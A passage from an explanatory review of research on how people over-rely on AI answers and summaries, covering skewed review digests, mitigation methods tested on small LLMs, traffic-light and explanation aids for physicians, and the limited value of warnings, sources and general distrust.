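People do sometimes open the sources, though. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website in late 2024. A randomly chosen group saw an AI answer above the usual results, with citations to up to five articles. In this group, the share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary result fell by 21 percentage points, but the share that led to a click on a cited article rose by 14. These readers opened 18 percent fewer articles per search but searched 29 percent more often, so they opened 6 percent more articles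 overall.

The setting probably explains much of the difference from Google. People who search a newspaper's website usually want to read articles, while many Google users want a quick fact. Neither setting closely resembles a product page, where shoppers can scroll down to the reviews without clicking a link. The best evidence for shopping is still the Trip.com experiment, in which users with digests read fewer detailed reviews.

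### Opening a source without checking it

A reader who clicks on a source may not be checking the summary against it. Lee and colleagues point out that readers may also click because they want more detail or because the answer left something out. Someone who opens an article to learn more about a point in the summary may never notice what the summary omitted.

Even people who have been asked to judge an answer often don't look at its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They checked references most often with ChatGPT, and even there the rates were only about 22 percent for previewing a reference with the cursor and 12 percent for clicking on it. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including with systems whose references were less accurate. The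 sample was very small, and the students may have already known some answers, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. They also didn't have to make any decisions based on the answers.

Respondents to the survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) described themselves as moderately careful. Their average agreement with a statement about often double-checking AI answers was 3.41, where 3 is roughly neutral, and they were neutral about whether they assume that AI answers are accurate until proven otherwise. Almost 39 percent said that a high-stakes subject prompts them to check, so people might check health advice more often than advice about garbage bags. Even so, the physicians reviewing medical advice missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts.

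## What reduces the skew or its effect

People seldom open the sources behind a summary, so the most useful remedy would be a summary that doesn't need correcting. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways to improve the output of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Fifteen were for summaries and three were for true-or-false questions about news.

### Changing how a model writes a summary

The simplest method is a warning prompt, with instructions to be an "unbiased summarizer", keep the original sentiment and cover every part of the text. Other prompts add steps, such as having the model describe the beginning, middle and end in turn, or criticise its own draft and rewrite it.

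Another approach cuts the text into thirds, summarises each one separately with a third of the permitted length, and joins the results.

Some methods adjust the probability a model gives each possible next word as it writes. One method multiplies the probability of negative words by 0.3 and doubles that of keywords from the middle of the text. Suppose a model has written "the battery is" and gives "poor" a probability of 50 percent, "adequate" 30 percent and "good" 20 percent. The method cuts "poor" to 15 percent. After rescaling so that the total is 100 again, "poor" has 23 percent, "adequate" 46 percent and "good" 31 percent. A model that always picks the most likely word now writes "adequate" instead of "poor".

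Mirostat, a method for controlling randomness, measures how surprising each chosen word was:

surprise = −log(probability that the model gave the word)

The method makes the choice of the next word more random when the text is becoming too predictable, and less random when it is becoming too surprising. Alessa and colleagues hoped this would stop a model from giving too much weight to the opening sentences.

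These are the results for the Amazon reviews, with the framing-change fraction first and the primacy score second, both in percent:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 / 7.4 | 14.5 / 7.0 | 34.5 / 5.4 |
| Warning prompt | 24.0 / 19.7 | 15.2 / 22.9 | 25.5 / 14.5 |
| Separate summaries of each third | 20.7 / 15.4 | 15.1 / 15.1 | 22.6 / 11.2 |
| Fewer negative words | 18.9 / 17.3 | 13.6 / 18.4 | 25.0 / 9.8 |
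| Controlled randomness | 20.0 / 12.2 | 13.8 / 15.5 | 33.2 / 4.2 |

Testing 15 methods on three models and two kinds of text gave 90 results. The framing-change fraction fell in 27 of them, including all 15 for Phi-3-mini on the reviews, but every method made Llama-3.2-3B worse on the reviews. The primacy score fell in only one of the 90 results, when Phi-3-mini summarised reviews with controlled randomness. On the interviews, controlled randomness raised Phi-3-mini's framing changes from 26.2 to 34.3 percent.

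Phi-3-mini improved a lot on the reviews, but this may have little to do with how the methods work. Even shuffling each review's sentences at random, which makes it harder to follow, reduced framing changes from 34.5 to 28.2 percent. The original prompt probably suited this model so badly that almost any change helped. Llama-3-8B's best result was nine fewer changes of tone in 1,000 reviews, which could easily be chance.

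Alessa and colleagues suggest that the trade-offs arise because methods that spread a model's attention more evenly can also interfere with its interpretation of the sentiment. According to UC San Diego's press release, no method worked in every case, and some made models less reliable in other ways.

### Did the summaries really get worse?

The primacy results are suspicious because summarising each third separately doubled Llama-3-8B's primacy score, even though it gives every part of the review about the same space. One possible reason is that the embeddings overweight the opening of the review, which still comes first in the joined summary.

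Summary length may matter too. With nearly every method, the summaries became more similar to all three parts of the source, as longer summaries would. Length may also explain the high primacy scores that Alessa and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B. On the reviews, five quite different prompts gave Llama-3.2-3B almost the same primacy score, between 19.7 and 20.6 percent, so the cause is probably something the prompts had in common. A fair test would compare each method with a plain request for a summary of the same length.

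### Fewer complaints by design

Suppressing negative words reduced Llama-3-8B's framing changes on the Amazon reviews the most, but it can also skew summaries. The most common change on these reviews was from positive to neutral, so a method that removes complaints can lower the framing-change fraction by keeping more summaries positive, even if it softens some of the negative ones. If 75 percent of the reviews were positive, a model that made every summary positive would change the framing of 25 percent of them, compared with Phi-3-mini's original 34.5 percent.

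The interview results fit this explanation. Changes from negative to neutral were already the most common kind for the interviews, and suppressing negative words made all three models worse. Llama-3.2-3B's rate rose from 22.1 to 29.6 percent.

A shop that used this method would hide information that dissatisfied customers had tried to pass on. A safer method would correct each summary toward its own source, whichever way it had drifted, and count softened complaints separately from softened praise.

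### Asking the model how sure it is

For the news questions, the most successful method was to ask a model to label each answer "high confidence" or "low confidence". Strict accuracy requires a model to accept a true item and reject its negated copy. On recent news, it rose from 8 to 29 percent for Phi-3-mini and from 15 to 23 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, but fell from 21 to 19 percent for Llama-3-8B.

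The confidence labels would have been of little use to a reader. Llama-3-8B labeled at least 98 percent of its answers high-confidence, but it got both halves of a pair right less than a fifth of the time. Phi-3-mini improved mainly because it stopped answering "false" to nearly everything.

Telling the models when their training data ended made all three worse on recent news. The prompt still required "true" or "false" and told them to predict events after the cutoff, so they couldn't use that date as a reason to decline.

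### Newer models

There is no comparable test of the 18 methods on current models. The closest evidence is on question answering. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to five different positions. In English, accuracy differed between the best and worst positions by 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but by 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. With 500 questions per position, a two-point gap is only ten questions.

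On multiple-choice questions, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 5.1 points. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points with or without it. But newer models don't always have small gaps. With the same prompt in Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points.

These results are encouraging, but they don't settle whether newer models summarise evenly. A model that can answer a question about a complaint in the middle of a review may still leave that complaint out of a summary, because the question has a right answer to find, while a summary requires the model to choose what matters.

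Prompts can make newer models somewhat safer in medicine. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that prompts that put safety first reduced the share of responses with critical safety concerns from 16.2 to 8.9 percent. But 11.7 percent of the responses to those prompts still showed some bias, so a hospital would still need a way to help clinicians catch the remaining unsafe or biased responses.

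### A traffic light from other models

Qazi and colleagues tested one such aid in 2026 with 72 physicians who had training in AI. The physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained errors. The aid combined a reminder of ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy on a benchmark with a traffic-light rating that three other models gave the advice. It raised the physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points.

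The 7.6-point gain is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to planted errors in the team's earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and physicians. If the gain is an average over all six cases and the aid helped only when the advice was flawed, physicians gained about 15 points on the three cases with flawed advice. But some of the gain may have come from the cases with sound advice, if physicians were more willing to accept it when they saw a green light. The physicians also received both parts of the aid together, so the traffic light's separate effect is unknown.

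The benchmark figure seems less useful. A physician who knows that a model is right 90 percent of the time on a test has a reason to trust it in general, but can't tell from that figure which patients it will get wrong.

A traffic light does give such a clue, as long as the models that set it don't share the adviser's mistakes. Suppose each of three models overlooks 20 percent of errors. All three will miss fewer than 1 error in 100 if they do so independently, but 20 in 100 if they overlook the same ones. The physician will see a green light on each error that all three miss.

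Planted errors probably make a traffic light seem more effective than it would be in a hospital. Researchers can plant an error that other models have no particular tendency to make, whereas a model's own error often comes from a case that is hard for every model. A trial that used models' own errors would be more informative, especially if it reported how often physicians accepted wrong advice marked with a green light.

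### Explanations when the model is wrong

An explanation could also help a doctor notice a mistake. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The first kind gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second listed five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third gave step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and CT or MRI images.

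| Output | Gain in accuracy over working alone (95% interval) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was also correct. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the top diagnosis.

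Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but it did so only compared with the list, not with a bare diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The advantage of reasoning over a bare diagnosis seems to come mainly from cases where the model was right. Reasoning step by step also made GPT-4 itself more accurate, as it got 80 percent of cases right instead of 75.

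The reasoning format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0 percent with the reasoning and 95.8 percent with the list. This comparison excludes the cases where format was most likely to matter, so it doesn't prove that format is irrelevant.

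The list may have done poorly because a radiologist who reads five possibilities can feel that the list covers everything. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research in which people who saw several named options became less likely to think of ones that were missing.

However, GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, so the last column compares different sets of cases. Radiologists might have made some of the additional errors anyway, so the 63 to 80 percent may overstate how often they deferred to GPT-4.

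The radiologists themselves rated all three formats about equally helpful, despite the differences in accuracy.

### Warnings, sources and extra effort

A general warning is the easiest measure for shops and clinics to add, and it appears to be the least effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people deal with AI errors. In a randomised trial with medical students, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often they took its diagnostic advice. The warning is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to check.

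Telling people where a system tends to fail works better than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which such information helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. A review digest could include the note "This summary leaves out problems that fewer than 3 percent of reviewers reported." A shopper worried about a rare fault would then know to search the reviews.

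Cues tied to particular statements can also prompt people to check, as the red highlighting did for people comparing cars. But in a 400-person experiment that Blanchard and colleagues discuss, neither highlighting nor a disclaimer generally made people better at telling good advice from bad. Both reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some conditions, but in some conditions people also became more confident after poor decisions.

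Citing sources has mixed effects. In another experiment in the review, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. In Chanda and colleagues' study, however, physicians accepted both right and wrong answers more often when a citation seemed to support them. Sources probably help when they let readers settle the question quickly, and do harm when they only look relevant.

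Designers can also make people think harder, for example by asking questions about the answer instead of stating it. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), such methods can reduce overreliance, though people like them less, and questions that prompt reasoning can help people spot flawed claims. But *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing people to think made automation bias worse, and physicians who see too many alerts can start to ignore them.

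### Answer first or advice first?

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists ways to reduce overreliance, including the common suggestions of delaying the model's answer or having people decide before they see it. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little benefit afterwards.

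The two findings are compatible if early advice simply has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a doctor and a model would disagree on 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. Doctors end up with the model's answer in 80 percent of cases if they see it first and 50 percent if they see it later, regardless of who is right:

| Model right in | Doctor right in the end, advice first | Doctor right in the end, advice later |
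|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 disagreements | 62 | 50 |
| 50 of 100 disagreements | 50 | 50 |
| 40 of 100 disagreements | 44 | 50 |

With these assumptions, the model's advice should come first if the model is right in more than half of the disagreements. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the model was right in 78 percent of the cases where only the physician or only the model was initially right. Showing its answer first might therefore have raised average accuracy, while also causing more misdiagnoses among patients whose doctor would otherwise have been right.

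### Which link to act on

Remedies differ in whom they can reach:

| Acts on | Example | Helps people who never check? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | A separate summary of each part | Yes | Correcting one skew and adding another |
| Attention | A traffic light on each recommendation | Yes, if they notice it | False reassurance |
| Verification | Links to the source | No | Few people use them |
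| Order | Reviews above the digest | Yes, if they read the reviews | Weakening accurate summaries too |

Suppose skewed digests lead 100 customers a month to buy a headset they would otherwise have rejected. A method that halved the skew might prevent 50 of those purchases. If the digests linked to the original reviews, and 10 percent of these customers opened the links and half of those changed their minds, the links would prevent 5. In the experiment with Amazon digests, a digest had less than half as much influence when people read it after the reviews, so placing the digest after the reviews could prevent about as many purchases as halving the skew. But people who now read only the digest might not scroll through the reviews to reach it.

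When a shop has the source, it can check the summary against it, which favours fixing the text. In diagnosis, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a hospital has to rely more on cues and the doctor's judgement. Links to the notes are also more useful there than in a shop, because a clinician has a professional duty to check. Even so, making checks quick matters as much as making them possible. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking is more worthwhile.

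Organisations may prefer warnings because they are cheap and seem to offer legal protection. Blanchard and colleagues cite a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Can general distrust help?

Some people already distrust AI and are influenced by it anyway, so making them more distrustful may not help much. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) showed people a message meant to lower their trust in AI-generated information before they read a misleading article. Blanchard and colleagues report that the message lowered trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning. Correcting the article afterwards did reduce its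 influence, according to the Royal Society's press release. But a correction requires someone to know what is wrong with the text, and a shop that knew what was wrong with a digest could fix it instead.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people moved towards a politically biased model's position even when it conflicted with their own party's. Those who knew more about AI were slightly less affected, but this was only a weak correlation, so it doesn't establish that teaching people about AI would protect them. Another reason for doubt is that the physicians who had 20 hours of training still followed planted errors.

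Distrust can also do harm if people distrust right and wrong advice equally. If such distrust had halved both the number of wrong answers that the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study corrected and the number of right ones they abandoned, their accuracy would have risen by about 6 percentage points instead of 12. Distrust would help only if it made people reject wrong advice more than right advice, or if the advice was wrong often enough.

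Distrust alone probably doesn't help when a summary leaves something out. A shopper may doubt every word in a summary of a headset's reviews and still not learn that the microphone fails. The shopper would have to read the reviews, or the summary would have to mention the fault.
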